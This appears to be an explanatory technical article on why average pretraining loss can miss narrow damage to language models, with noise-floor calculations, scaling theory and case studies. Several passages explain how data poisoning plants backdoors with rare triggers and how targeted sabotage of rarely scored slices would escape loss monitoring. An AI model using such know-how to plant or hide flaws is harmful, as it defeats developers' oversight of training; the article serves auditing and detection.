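# Narrow degradations that average pretraining loss does not show

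## What pretraining loss measures and what counts as a narrow degradation

A large language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. A training program feeds the model text, often trillions of words and word fragments, and after each batch adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it would have predicted that batch a little better. A run can use thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for weeks. Engineers monitor it mainly through the average loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. The loss drops steeply at first and then falls slowly for the rest of the run.

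A narrow degradation is damage to a model that barely changes its average pretraining loss. The model gets worse at one language, subject or skill, or learns a harmful response to one rare phrase, and behaves normally everywhere else. Anyone who has to vouch for a training run needs to know how much of this damage can occur while the loss curve looks normal, and that depends on what the loss averages.

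### One sentence, token by token

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position, called cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, and about 6.9 if it was 0.001.

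The example sentence is "Table salt is sodium chloride." We assume that each word is a single token, and the probabilities are invented.

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 0.0005 | 7.60 |
| salt | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| is | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| sodium | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| chloride | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| . | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The losses add up to 15.95 nats, or 2.66 per token. The nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural, and it equals about 1.44 bits. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss. Here it is about 14, so the model's average uncertainty was about the same as that of an even choice among 14 tokens.

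Almost half of the sentence's loss comes from its first word, which is very hard to predict. The word that depends on knowing chemistry, "chloride", adds almost nothing because the model gives it a probability of 0.95. Suppose a fault cuts that probability to 0.095. A model that picks words according to its probabilities will then get the compound wrong nine times in ten. The loss on that token rises by 2.3 nats, and the average for the sentence rises from 2.66 to 3.04. Over a million tokens, the same change raises the average by only about two millionths of a nat.

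Loss on real text is just as unevenly distributed. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, added up the loss by vocabulary entry and found that 5% of the entries accounted for roughly half of it. These entries are common strings that are easy to predict on average but contribute a lot of loss because they occur so often. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, found that in models that read text one byte at a time, the loss is close to zero at many positions and the large losses are concentrated near the edges of word-like chunks. A good part of any average therefore reflects common words and the starts of words, and rather little reflects recall of facts such as what table salt is.

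A drawback of loss per token is that it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes one remedy, bits per byte, which is the total loss in bits divided by the number of bytes in the text. The salt sentence has a total loss of 23 bits and is 30 bytes long, so it scores 0.77 bits per byte.

Bits per byte is only a partial remedy. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) point out in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that it equals tokens per byte times bits per token, and that a change of tokenizer alters both factors without the changes cancelling. They scored untrained models that spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. A larger vocabulary means more bits per token but fewer tokens, and on English web text the product is lowest at around 24,000 entries, so one tokenizer can score better than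 another before any training. The problem persists after training. When one network was trained with 85 different tokenizers on the same documents, the correlation between bits per byte and benchmark scores ranged from +0.02 to −0.30 on four benchmarks, whereas a dependable measure would have shown a strongly negative correlation. Part of the reason is that bits per byte depends on how well a model predicts the form of an answer as well as its content, while a multiple-choice score depends only on which option ranks highest. Someone checking a run can avoid the problem by comparing it with a reference run that uses the same tokenizer, because loss per token and bits per byte then always rank the two models the same way on the same text.

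### Training loss and held-out loss

Measuring training loss takes no extra computation, since the program already computes it on every batch to update the model. As long as each batch is new, it also shows how well the model predicts unseen text, because the program computes it before the model has learned from that batch. But a model that trains on the same pages many times can memorise them, and its training loss then falls further than its ability rises. Teams therefore keep some text out of training and measure the loss on it at intervals. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained on the same text up to 64 times and used five million held-out documents from the open corpus Dolma-3. Copies of held-out text can still end up in the training data, so Magnusson and colleagues delete any training document that shares a substantial paragraph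 with their test text.

A held-out set helps guard against memorisation but does much less to guard against faults in the data, because the held-out data usually comes from the same pipeline as the training data. Suppose a cleaning script strips the letters þ and ð from every web page before the data is split. The model learns to write Icelandic without them, and it scores well on the held-out set because the letters are missing there too.

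Changes in the data can also shift the loss for reasons unrelated to ability. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide to how the company trained its small open model SmolLM3, notes that training on Wikipedia yields a lower loss than training on web pages because the next token is easier to predict, and that the resulting model is not necessarily more capable.

### Why teams rely on the average

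People still rely on pretraining loss because it takes almost no extra compute to measure, is available at every training step, and is smoother than a test score. Small models do little better than guess on benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school math problems, so their accuracy stays flat even while the probability they assign to the correct answers is rising. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an experiment with 25 training corpora in which measures based on such probabilities made five standard benchmarks over 80% predictable with 0.01% of the full compute.

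Average pretraining loss usually tracks general ability. When Qin and colleagues plotted benchmark results against held-out bits per byte, models of 14 million to 600 million parameters fell on a single curve, whether their extra training text consisted of repeats or paraphrases. This is good evidence that loss is a guide to overall quality, but weak evidence about any one subject or skill, because each point on the curve is an average over several benchmarks and all the models learned from the same corpus. Hugging Face similarly says that loss can be sufficient for many architecture choices, but that effects on particular capabilities such as mathematics may "get washed away in the average loss".

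Some workflows now use average loss alone to decide whether to keep a change. Fortune (2026) described a loop built by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an AI agent edits one training file, runs an experiment for a fixed time and keeps the edit if it lowers bits per byte on held-out text. The agent would keep an edit that lowered this average even if it made the model much worse at Icelandic.

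### Slices and the damage confined to them

A slice is any definable part of the data or inputs, such as a language, a subject, a skill, a file format, or all documents above a certain length. Slices can overlap. For example, a Portuguese text about kidney disease belongs to at least two. The slice weight is the slice's share of all scored tokens. The 546 "domains" of Magnusson and colleagues are slices, and include single Reddit forums, programming languages and academic fields.

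The weight of each kind of text in the average loss depends on the chosen test text, not on importance. Magnusson and colleagues took about 100,000 tokens from most of their domains, which gives ordinary web text a far smaller weight in their benchmark than it has in most training corpora. They also included only English and code, so every other human language has a weight at or near zero, and a model could lose all ability in Portuguese with little or no change in its score.

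A narrow degradation is a loss of capability or a change of behaviour that affects only slices of small weight. The broken Icelandic is an example in a language. Rathi and Radford (2026) deliberately produced a well-measured example in a subject, medicine. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, they tested whether a developer could keep knowledge of a dangerous field out of a model, with medicine as a harmless stand-in. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text, and training either left those tokens out of the loss or also hid them from the model. The largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, then scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Rathi and Radford saw no noticeable drop on biology, the other sciences or non-scientific subjects.

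The same skill is used in many subjects. Carrying digits in long addition matters in invoices, physics homework and program output, but only a small fraction of the tokens in each depend on it. A model that had lost this skill would make mistakes on those tokens and write fluently everywhere else.

The last kind of degradation appears only when the input contains a specific pattern, called a trigger. Behaviour planted in a model this way is called a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model, although they made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

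### Existence, effect on the average, and detectability

Arguments about whether a loss curve "would have shown" a fault tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether the damage exists, which only a test on the affected slice can settle. The second is whether the damage changes the average loss. The change is roughly the extra loss on the slice multiplied by the slice weight. The third is whether that change can be distinguished from chance, which depends on the noise floor, the spread in loss between healthy runs that differ only in accidental ways.

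A narrow degradation can exist without measurably changing the average loss. If a backdoor's trigger phrase never occurs in the held-out text, the backdoor contributes nothing directly to the average. Losing the ability to do long addition would change the average, but probably by far too little to detect. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance study, reports that even the same training configuration produced visibly different losses on different network layouts, because the layout changes the order in which the machines add rounded numbers. A normal-looking loss curve shows only that nothing stood out from chance, though people often take it to mean that nothing is wrong.

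### Where the damage comes from

Bugs in numerical code are one source of narrow degradations. Training relies on kernels, small programs that each run a single operation on a GPU, and some kernels fail only on particular inputs. *Racer* (2026) catalogues 82 kernel bugs in 23 libraries, 76 of them previously unknown. One of these kernels should return zero for any input at or below a threshold, but it lets through a value exactly equal to the threshold. Random tests almost never produce that value. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced an anomaly in a production run at ByteDance to a kernel that corrupted a few rows of the model's table of token representations, but only on rare patterns of tokens.

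Hardware can also compute wrongly without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. This is routine at scale. Meta's figures for runs on 16,000 GPUs, quoted by Zheng and colleagues, work out to about one such fault every eight days, and Google reports one every week or two. Zheng and colleagues took 23 defective GPUs out of service and found that their errors depended on the kernel, the number format and sometimes the size of the input values. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults, found that the training loss often looks normal while the corruption continues. None of this proves that a bad GPU produces *narrow* damage. Every update changes weights that the whole model shares, so an error that began with a few unusual inputs may spread, fade or end in a visible loss spike.

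Changes in the data have the clearest link to particular slices. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtering out text related to biological threats reduced the models to chance on one style of question about the subject, but they kept their general knowledge. A careless filter could cause the same loss in a subject that somebody needs the model to know.

An insider could also introduce any of these faults as sabotage, and an outsider might be able to plant documents where a web crawler will collect them. The loss is computed only from the model's probabilities and the text, so it doesn't show whether a fault was deliberate. If a malicious filter and a careless one remove the same pages, the loss curves will be the same, and the same checks could find the damage.

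A saboteur can choose to damage a model on a slice of text that the held-out set barely contains and no benchmark covers, and the medical experiment suggests that this targeting can be quite precise. Accidental damage may well fall on text that makes up much of the held-out set, such as English prose or common code, and then it appears in the loss curve. With targeted damage, the average loss may even improve. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), models trained on data with the biology removed finished with a lower loss on the remaining general text than models trained on everything, because more of their compute had gone into that text.

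## Calculating how far a narrow change can move the average

The average loss is a weighted sum, so simple arithmetic gives the effect of a narrow degradation on it. Sort the scored tokens into slices so that every token belongs to exactly one slice. If *w* is the weight of a slice and *ℓ* is the average loss on its tokens, the average over all the text is

*L* = *w*₁*ℓ*₁ + *w*₂*ℓ*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*ℓ*ₙ

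When two models with the same tokenizer read the same text, the weights are the same for both. The difference between their averages is therefore

Δ*L* = *w*₁Δ*ℓ*₁ + *w*₂Δ*ℓ*₂ + … + *w*ₙΔ*ℓ*ₙ

Both equations hold exactly for any model. Real slices overlap, but every token is either inside a given slice or outside it. If only the loss on that slice changes, Δ*L* = *w*Δ*ℓ*.

Suppose Icelandic makes up 0.1% of the scored tokens and a fault raises the loss on it by 0.5 nats per token. The average loss rises by only 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 nats, because the increase is averaged over all the scored tokens.

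Half a nat is a lot of damage for the slice itself, because the model now gives the correct next token, on a geometric average, only 61% of the probability it used to. The damage can also be expressed as lost compute. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters on mostly English web text and fitted the formula 1.030 + 60.894 × *C*^−0.084 for the lowest loss reachable with *C* arithmetic operations. At 10²¹ operations the formula gives about 2.08 nats. From there, the 0.0005-nat rise in average loss is equivalent to cutting compute by about 0.6%, as if the run had stopped very slightly early. If Icelandic scales roughly as English does, the 0.5-nat rise in Icelandic loss is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about 100.

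The terms of the sum can also have opposite signs. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two 1.4-billion-parameter models, one of which also trained on copies of the text with random words masked out. Their average losses differed by about 0.03 nats, but the model trained on masked text had a loss at least one nat lower on 6.61% of the held-out tokens and at least one nat higher on 5.41%. These large differences, on about one token in eight, mostly cancelled in the average.

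### The noise floor

A change of 0.0005 nats is too small to be useful to an engineer, because healthy runs differ by at least that much. Two runs with different random seeds end at slightly different losses because the seed, a number, fixes chance choices such as the model's initial weights and the order of the training data.

Ajroldi and colleagues measured this spread by training a 50-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens with five different seeds. The standard deviation of the held-out loss was 0.0027 nats. They attributed 0.00063 to the finite size of the held-out set and 0.00267 to the seed. (Standard deviations combine through their squares, so these two don't simply add up to the total.) The spread was up to three times as large with higher learning rates or smaller batches, which would make it about 0.008. The damage to Icelandic moved the average by less than a fifth of 0.0027.

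Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the chance errors follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval around 0.00267 runs from about 0.0016 to 0.0077.

There is little evidence from larger models. Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated some of their runs with four seeds and estimated a standard deviation of 0.003. Their models had roughly 40 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but they were translation models with a different architecture and much smaller test sets. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens and extrapolated the loss to an infinitely large model. The extrapolated loss varied by at most 0.02 nats across three seeds. Extrapolation tends to magnify noise,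 so the individual runs probably varied less.

Xu and colleagues report a mean loss of 3.347 over five seeds for their ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model, and a loss of 3.3396 for one particular seed. If that run is among the five, its deviation of 0.0074 from the mean implies a standard deviation across seeds of at least 0.004. This model saw only 100 million distinct tokens, 16 times each, so it is a poor guide to a run on trillions of fresh tokens.

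These figures give no sign that the spread vanishes by a billion parameters, but they all come from runs far smaller than a frontier run. A company is unlikely to repeat a months-long run just to measure its noise floor. The calculations below use a spread of 0.00267, and their thresholds scale in proportion to it, so if the true spread for a large model is ten times smaller, the thresholds are too.

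The loss on a single training batch is even noisier, because each batch contains different text. The sampling error of 0.00063 applies to a held-out set of 204,800 sequences. For a batch of 1,024 sequences, or about four million tokens, the same variation between sequences gives an error of about 0.009. Averaging over many batches smooths the training curve but doesn't remove the effect of the seed, which shifts the loss for the whole run.

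### The smallest change in a slice that would show

Consider a trusted reference run and a suspect run with different seeds. If each final loss has a standard deviation of σ and the chance errors are independent, the difference between the losses has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. By a common rule of thumb, a difference counts as real if it exceeds two standard deviations, which a pair of healthy runs will do about one time in twenty. With σ = 0.00267 the averages must differ by 0.0076 nats. If all of the difference has to come from one slice, then

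smallest visible Δ*ℓ* = 2 × √2 × σ ÷ *w*

| Slice weight | Rise in the average if the slice worsens by 0.5 nats | Smallest visible slice shift, σ = 0.00267 | Smallest visible slice shift, σ = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.076 | 0.23 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.76 | 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 7.6 | 23 |
| 0.01% | 0.00005 | 76 | 230 |

A model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens has a loss of ln 200,000, or 12.2 nats. If the healthy model's loss on Icelandic is 2 nats, that loss can rise by about 10 nats before it reaches this level. If Icelandic has a weight of 0.1% in the average, its loss must rise by 7.6 nats before the change shows in the average. By then the model assigns the correct next token about 1/1,900 of its former probability, and anyone who asked it for a sentence of Icelandic would notice the damage.

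For a slice of 0.01%, even blind guessing would not show in the average loss. A confidently wrong model can have a loss above 12.2 nats on the slice, but reaching 76 nats would require it to give the correct tokens probabilities of around 10⁻³³.

Detecting damage reliably takes a larger shift than these thresholds suggest. Damage exactly at the threshold pushes the difference past it only about half the time, because chance is as likely to reduce the difference as to increase it. To catch the damage with 80% probability, the slice shift must be about 1.4 times as large, or 10.7 nats for a slice of 0.1%. Adding reference runs helps only a little. Averaging them reduces the error in the reference loss but not in the suspect run's loss, so even an unlimited number of reference runs lowers the threshold for that slice by no more than a factor of √2, from 7.6 to 5.3 nats.

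### Skills with very small weights

The arithmetic matters in practice only if important abilities have small weights in the average. We can find the weight of a language or subject by counting its tokens. The tokens that depend on a skill such as carrying digits are harder to count, but one theory of how models learn gives an estimate of how small the weights of such skills might be.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues tried to explain how average loss can fall smoothly as models grow while particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. They proposed that models learn discrete units, called quanta, such as a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. In their account, some quanta help predict far more tokens than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. They also proposed that how often quanta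 are needed follows a power law, like the one Zipf observed for words, so a few quanta are needed very often and a great many are needed rarely.

A power law for the loss follows in a few steps. Number the quanta from the most used to the least used, and suppose that each token depends on at most one of them. The share of tokens that depends on quantum number *k* is

*p*ₖ = *k*^−(α+1) ÷ ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1), the value of the Riemann zeta function, makes the shares add up to 1. A token has a loss of *b* before the model learns the relevant quantum and *a* afterwards. A model with the first *n* quanta then has an average loss of *a*, plus *b* − *a* times the total share of the quanta it lacks. An integral approximates that total share as *n*^−α ÷ (α × ζ(α+1)), so

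*L* ≈ *a* + (*b* − *a*) × *n*^−α ÷ (α × ζ(α+1))

If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, *n* grows in proportion to the size of the model, and the loss above its floor falls as the size to the power −α. If the model instead needs a minimum number of training examples to learn each quantum, the last one learned has a share inversely proportional to the amount of data *D*. Then *n* grows as *D*^(1/(α+1)), and the loss above its floor falls as *D*^(−α/(α+1)). Each new quantum lowers the loss in a small step, and there are so many steps that the curve looks smooth.

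In this model, losing quantum *k* raises the average by *p*ₖ × (*b* − *a*). Michaud and colleagues measured α as about 0.083 for a family of language models. With that value, and if, for illustration, a missing quantum adds 2 nats to the loss on each token that needs it, losing the 10th most used quantum raises the average by 0.013 nats, the 100th by 0.0011 and the 1,000th by 0.00009. Given the threshold of 0.0076, the loss of a single quantum would be detectable only if it were among the 16 most used.

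Damage to many rare skills at once can still raise the average enough to be detected. If the model lost every quantum from 1,001 to 2,000, the average would rise by about 0.06 nats, eight times the threshold. Losing about 85 quanta near the 1,000th place would be enough to reach the threshold.

### How well the quantization model is supported

The clearest support comes from a problem that Michaud and colleagues built to fit the theory. They trained small networks on 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, the network had to decide whether the number of ones among three specific bits was odd or even, and other input bits identified the puzzle. Some puzzles came up far more often than others, following a power law. The average loss fell smoothly with more parameters, more data and longer training, while on each individual puzzle the network failed up to some point and then quickly succeeded. This shows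 that the mechanism can work, but leaves open whether ordinary text has the same structure.

For ordinary text, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models, and recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens at each model size. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one size, as the theory predicts for a token that depends on a single quantum. On most tokens it improved at several sizes. They interpret these as tokens that several quanta help to predict, but acknowledge that there may be no underlying discreteness. They also had only one run per model size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

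They then tried to find individual quanta. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently, they computed the gradient, which is the direction in which training on that token would push the model's weights, and grouped tokens with similar gradients. Many groups had a recognizable theme, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. When they ranked the groups by size, the sizes fell with a slope of −1.24 on logarithmic axes, while the theory predicts −1.08 for these models. They put the method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but also with quite a wide range of other slopes.

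Later work on scaling formulas gives the quantization model some indirect support. The Chinchilla formula adds one term for model size and another for the amount of data, so extra data helps a small model and a large one equally. A formula that Michaud derived from the quantization model links size and data. When Xu and colleagues fitted both formulas to 20 runs, the typical error was 0.0125 nats for Michaud's formula and 0.0265 for Chinchilla, even though Michaud's has one fewer adjustable constant. Ajroldi and colleagues also got better predictions for their largest model from a formula that links size and data. But such a link does not require discrete skills, and Xu and colleagues reduced the error to 0.008 nats by adding a constant that the original theory lacks.

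Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that quanta are discrete, and that it might be simpler to treat scaling as a smooth process. They also assume that quanta are independent, though some skills plainly build on others. A rival explanation of scaling laws treats learning as the gradual approximation of a smooth function. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* uses a theory from physics to combine the two accounts. In this theory, natural data forms either one dominant continuous structure or many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law.

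The case against relying on average loss holds whether abilities are learned smoothly or in discrete steps, because the average is a weighted sum either way. The quantization model adds a reason to expect a great many abilities with tiny weights, and a rough idea of how quickly those weights shrink. The figure of 16 visible quanta is also only a rough estimate.

### Large slices and damage that spreads

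The argument is weakest for common kinds of text. If English prose makes up half of the scored tokens, a rise of 0.015 nats in its loss is enough to show in the average. By the formula of Ajroldi and colleagues, cutting compute by about 16% would have the same effect. Text that makes up 10% of the tokens would need a rise of 0.076 nats, equivalent to losing more than half of the compute. Considerable damage could therefore be missed, but a fault that ruined a tenth of the data would certainly be visible. For text that makes up 1% of the tokens, the rise needed is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about 600.

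A more serious objection is that the damage may not be confined to one slice. Because the weights are shared, a fault that harms Icelandic may also slightly harm everything else. If the loss on the rest of the text rises by *s*, the average changes by *w*Δ*ℓ* + (1 − *w*)*s*. Because 1 − *w* is nearly 1, even a very small *s* can bring this change up to the threshold. For Icelandic, where *w* is 0.1% and Δ*ℓ* is 0.5 nats, the change reaches the threshold of 0.0076 once *s* is about 0.007, which is 1.4% of the rise on Icelandic. The average loss will then show that there is a problem, but not which slice is worst affected.

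There are theoretical reasons to expect a change in one skill to affect others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified picture in which each skill corresponds to a direction in the space of a model's weights, and the total loss is again a sum of skill losses weighted by frequency. If there are more skills than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so a change along one also alters others. Liu and colleagues say the assumption that skills contribute independently to the loss may not be fully realistic.

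Skills can interfere during training even when their directions are at right angles. Liu and colleagues showed this with an optimizer that updates the weights using only the sign of each gradient component. A frequent skill has the larger gradient and determines nearly all the signs, so the model makes little progress on a rare skill until it has learned the frequent one. They saw a similar delay when they trained a small network on two puzzles with Adam, a standard optimizer. A fault that slows the learning of a common skill could therefore delay rare ones too, and in that case the fault would be detectable from the common skill.

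The filtering experiments described earlier suggest otherwise. Rathi and Radford saw no noticeable drop in neighbouring subjects, and in *Beyond Data Filtering* *s* was even negative. Still, a spillover of only 0.007 nats could easily go unnoticed in an ordinary benchmark. It seems reasonable to assume that the damage is confined to one subject when data is missing, but this assumption is much less safe for a numerical fault, which corrupts weights regardless of subject.

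### Runs that share a seed

The thresholds in the table apply to runs with independent chance errors. If two runs start from the same weights and read the same data in the same order, they share much of the chance variation, which cancels in the difference between them. With a correlation of ρ between the errors, the standard deviation of the difference is σ × √(2(1 − ρ)). A correlation of 0.99 would divide every threshold by ten, lowering the one for Icelandic to 0.76 nats.

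Xu and colleagues paired their runs in this way. On the one seed for which they list exact losses, the ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model ended 0.0074 nats below its five-seed mean and the masked-text model ended 0.0088 below its own, so the gap between them was 0.031, almost the same as the mean gap of 0.030. Masked training lowered the loss on every seed at every size, even at 72 million parameters, where the average reduction was only about 0.006. Pairing did not remove all of the noise, since the reduction at that smallest size was 0.0023 on the listed seed, less than half the average.

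Some noise remains because small differences grow during training. Masking changed every update, so the paired runs drifted apart from the first step. Even a change of network layout can cause this drift, as happened in the ByteDance runs mentioned earlier. A faulty filter that deletes some pages adds more noise, because the pages after them move into different batches. The noise disappears only when the second run repeats every operation exactly, and then any difference is evidence of a change.

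### Text that the average leaves out

Lower noise does not help if the scored text contains none of the affected inputs. Their weight *w* is then zero, so *w*Δ*ℓ* is zero however bad the damage is. The average could move only if the change also affected the loss on other text.

This will usually be the case for a backdoor with a rare trigger. If a phrase occurs in one web document in a billion, a held-out set of five million documents has about a 0.5% chance of containing it. Including a few examples would not help much, because at the 0.00016% token share of the poisoned documents described earlier, the loss on each affected token would have to rise by about 4,700 nats to show in the average.

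The weight can also be zero within a language that the held-out set covers, as with the Icelandic text stripped of þ and ð. On that text, a model that could still write the two letters would score slightly worse than one that could not.

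## Models with equal loss and unequal abilities

Models with similar losses can differ widely in ability even when nobody has planted a flaw and nothing has broken. A reasonable change to a model's design or training settings may leave the average loss almost unchanged but make an ability that engineers weren't measuring much worse or much better.

### Twenty-six models and long documents

The best-documented case concerns long inputs. A model's context length is the number of tokens it can process at once. Training on long contexts takes a lot of compute, so developers usually pretrain with short ones and lengthen them in a brief final phase. They therefore have to choose the architecture long before they can see how well the model handles long documents.

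Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, in *Cracks in the Foundation*, measured how much those early decisions matter. They trained 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, together called OlmPool, on 140 billion tokens each. They then extended each model's context by training it on another 10 billion tokens in 64,000-token contexts. All the models had the same data in the same order, the same tokenizer and the same learning rate. They differed mainly in four design choices, each used in at least one of the Llama, Qwen and Olmo model families. All four affect attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens. Attention compares a "query" vector for the current position with a "key" vector for each earlier one.

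- QK norm rescales the queries and keys to a standard size, which makes training more stable.
- Grouped-query attention makes several queries share one set of keys, which saves memory when people use the model.
- Sliding windows limit three layers out of four to the last 4,096 tokens.
- A shorter pretraining context, of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192, makes pretraining cheaper.

After the extension, the models were tested on HELMET, a set of long-document tasks such as question answering and ranking search results. With inputs of 32,000 tokens, their scores ranged from 29.9 to 56.4, although their pretraining losses had all been between about 2.12 and 2.20 nats.

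The table shows how well various measures predicted the HELMET scores. R² is the share of the variation in scores that a straight-line fit accounts for. The last column converts R² into a rough typical error, calculated from the published scores. Guessing the average score for every model would give a typical error of 6.4 points.

| Measure | R² | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 0.29 | 5.4 |
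| Perplexity on Wikipedia articles, the best of 11 held-out sets | 0.39 | 5.0 |
| Average of 16 short benchmarks | 0.17 | 5.8 |
| HELMET with 8,000-token inputs, before the extension | 0.32 | 5.2 |
| Loss at the end of the extension | 0.06 | 6.2 |
| Number of the four design choices present | 0.67 | 3.7 |

Knowing the pretraining loss reduces the typical error by only one point. The short version of the same test is hardly better. The perplexity on Wikipedia articles may lead partly by luck, since it is the best of 11 compared on only 26 models.

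The loss during the extension predicted almost nothing, which is more surprising because that text was long. This is probably because a reader can guess most words in a long document from the few sentences before them. When Bertsch and colleagues scored only the tokens that depend on distant text, the result correlated closely with HELMET scores.

The differences in pretraining loss were too large to be only noise. In four pairs of models that differed only in their initial weights, the training loss changed by roughly 0.002 nats on average, less than 3% of the range across the pool. That is close to the noise floor of 0.0027 nats measured on models of 50 million parameters, so the noise floor may not shrink much by 7 billion, although these pairs also shared their data order. Losses in the pool differed by up to 30 times the effect of new initial weights, yet they still predicted little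 about how well the models handled long documents. The earlier calculation concerned damage too small to change the average loss, whereas in OlmPool the average did change, but mostly for reasons other than such damage.

Most of the four choices did little harm alone. In a model without grouped-query attention, sliding windows lowered the score by 1.1 points, which is well within chance, since new initial weights alone moved it by as much as 4.5 points. In models that already had grouped-query attention, sliding windows lowered the score by 9 points on average. QK norm was the most harmful single choice. Removing it from the Olmo design, along with a related change in where normalization happens, raised the score by 6 points. An engineer who tested the changes one at a time could reasonably have approved nearly all of them.

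More training did not close the gap. After 50 billion tokens of extension, the worst design still scored lower than the Llama design had after 1 billion. The gap between the worst design and one like Olmo's also remained in a longer pretraining run of 2 trillion tokens. Slow learning therefore probably does not explain the gap, at least up to those amounts of data.

In OlmPool, the ability to use text from 30,000 tokens back had zero weight in the average pretraining loss, because no pretraining sequence was longer than 8,192 tokens.

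### A skill that gets worse while the loss falls

The OlmPool comparison is between finished models, but a skill can also deteriorate within a single healthy run. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed one small skill through the training of Pythia, the family of open models that Michaud and colleagues also used. Each prompt mentions two people, such as Mary and John, then names John again as the one handing over a drink, and stops before the recipient's name. The correct continuation is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Dahiya and Blondin measured how often the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one. Random guessing would be right half the time.

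The Pythia model with 160 million parameters started near 50% accuracy, dropped to 31.7% at step 2,000, and later got almost every prompt right. Meanwhile, its loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text fell at every checkpoint, from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Accuracy also dipped in the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and in nine further runs of the smallest model with different seeds, data orders or initial weights, where the lowest accuracies averaged 27.7%. On prompts with new names and sentences, accuracy was 34.2%, so the dip wasn't specific to the original prompts.

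The average loss could hardly have shown this. At the low point, the model gave the right name an average probability of about 0.012 and the wrong name about 0.024. Swapping these probabilities would lower the loss on that token by about 0.7 nats, and very few tokens in ordinary text depend on this choice.

Dahiya and Blondin traced the dip to two mechanisms that develop at different times. Some attention heads, the units that carry information from one position to another, learn early to copy a name that has already appeared. This makes the model favour the repeated name. Another head later learns to suppress the repeated name, and the model then favours the correct one.

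They tested the copying part by replacing the output of the suspected heads with an average over prompts in which no name was repeated. The preference shifted towards the right name in all four models tested. When they changed the name that these heads read at its first mention, the heads promoted the new name, as a copying mechanism should. To test the suppression part, they transplanted the mature head's weights into the early model, which recovered 35% to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring. The explanation is therefore well supported, but something else must account for the rest of the improvement.

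The dip came within the first 3,000 of 143,000 steps, when the loss was falling steeply enough to hide almost any degradation. The models recovered completely, so a failed test at one checkpoint is weak evidence of a fault unless a reference run passes the same test at the same step.

### Zero-sum learning

The Pythia model got worse at one thing while getting better at most others. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) argue in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* that trade-offs between examples are normal for most of training. They call this zero-sum learning, where the model can't improve on some examples without getting worse on others by nearly as much.

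They trained models of 14 million to 472 million parameters and saved them at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. For each token of a held-out set of web text, they calculated how much its loss changed between one saved model and the next. If Δ*ℓ*ᵢ is the change for token *i*, the measure of interference is

*D* = 1 − |ΣΔ*ℓ*ᵢ| ÷ Σ|Δ*ℓ*ᵢ|

*D* is 0 when the loss on every token moves in the same direction and 1 when gains and losses cancel exactly. The size of the change in average loss is the average absolute change in token loss multiplied by 1 − *D*.

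In these models, the steep early fall in loss slowed abruptly after about 5,000 steps, mostly because of cancellation. During the slowdown, the average size of the token changes fell from 0.75 to 0.5 nats, which by itself would reduce progress by a factor of 1.5, while *D* rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which reduces it by a factor of 10.

A value of 0.95 means that the average loss falls by only 0.025 nats while the loss on individual tokens changes by an average of 0.5 nats. Averaged over all tokens, the decreases come to 0.2625 nats and the increases to 0.2375, so the increases cancel about 90% of the improvement. Before the slowdown, they canceled about a third.

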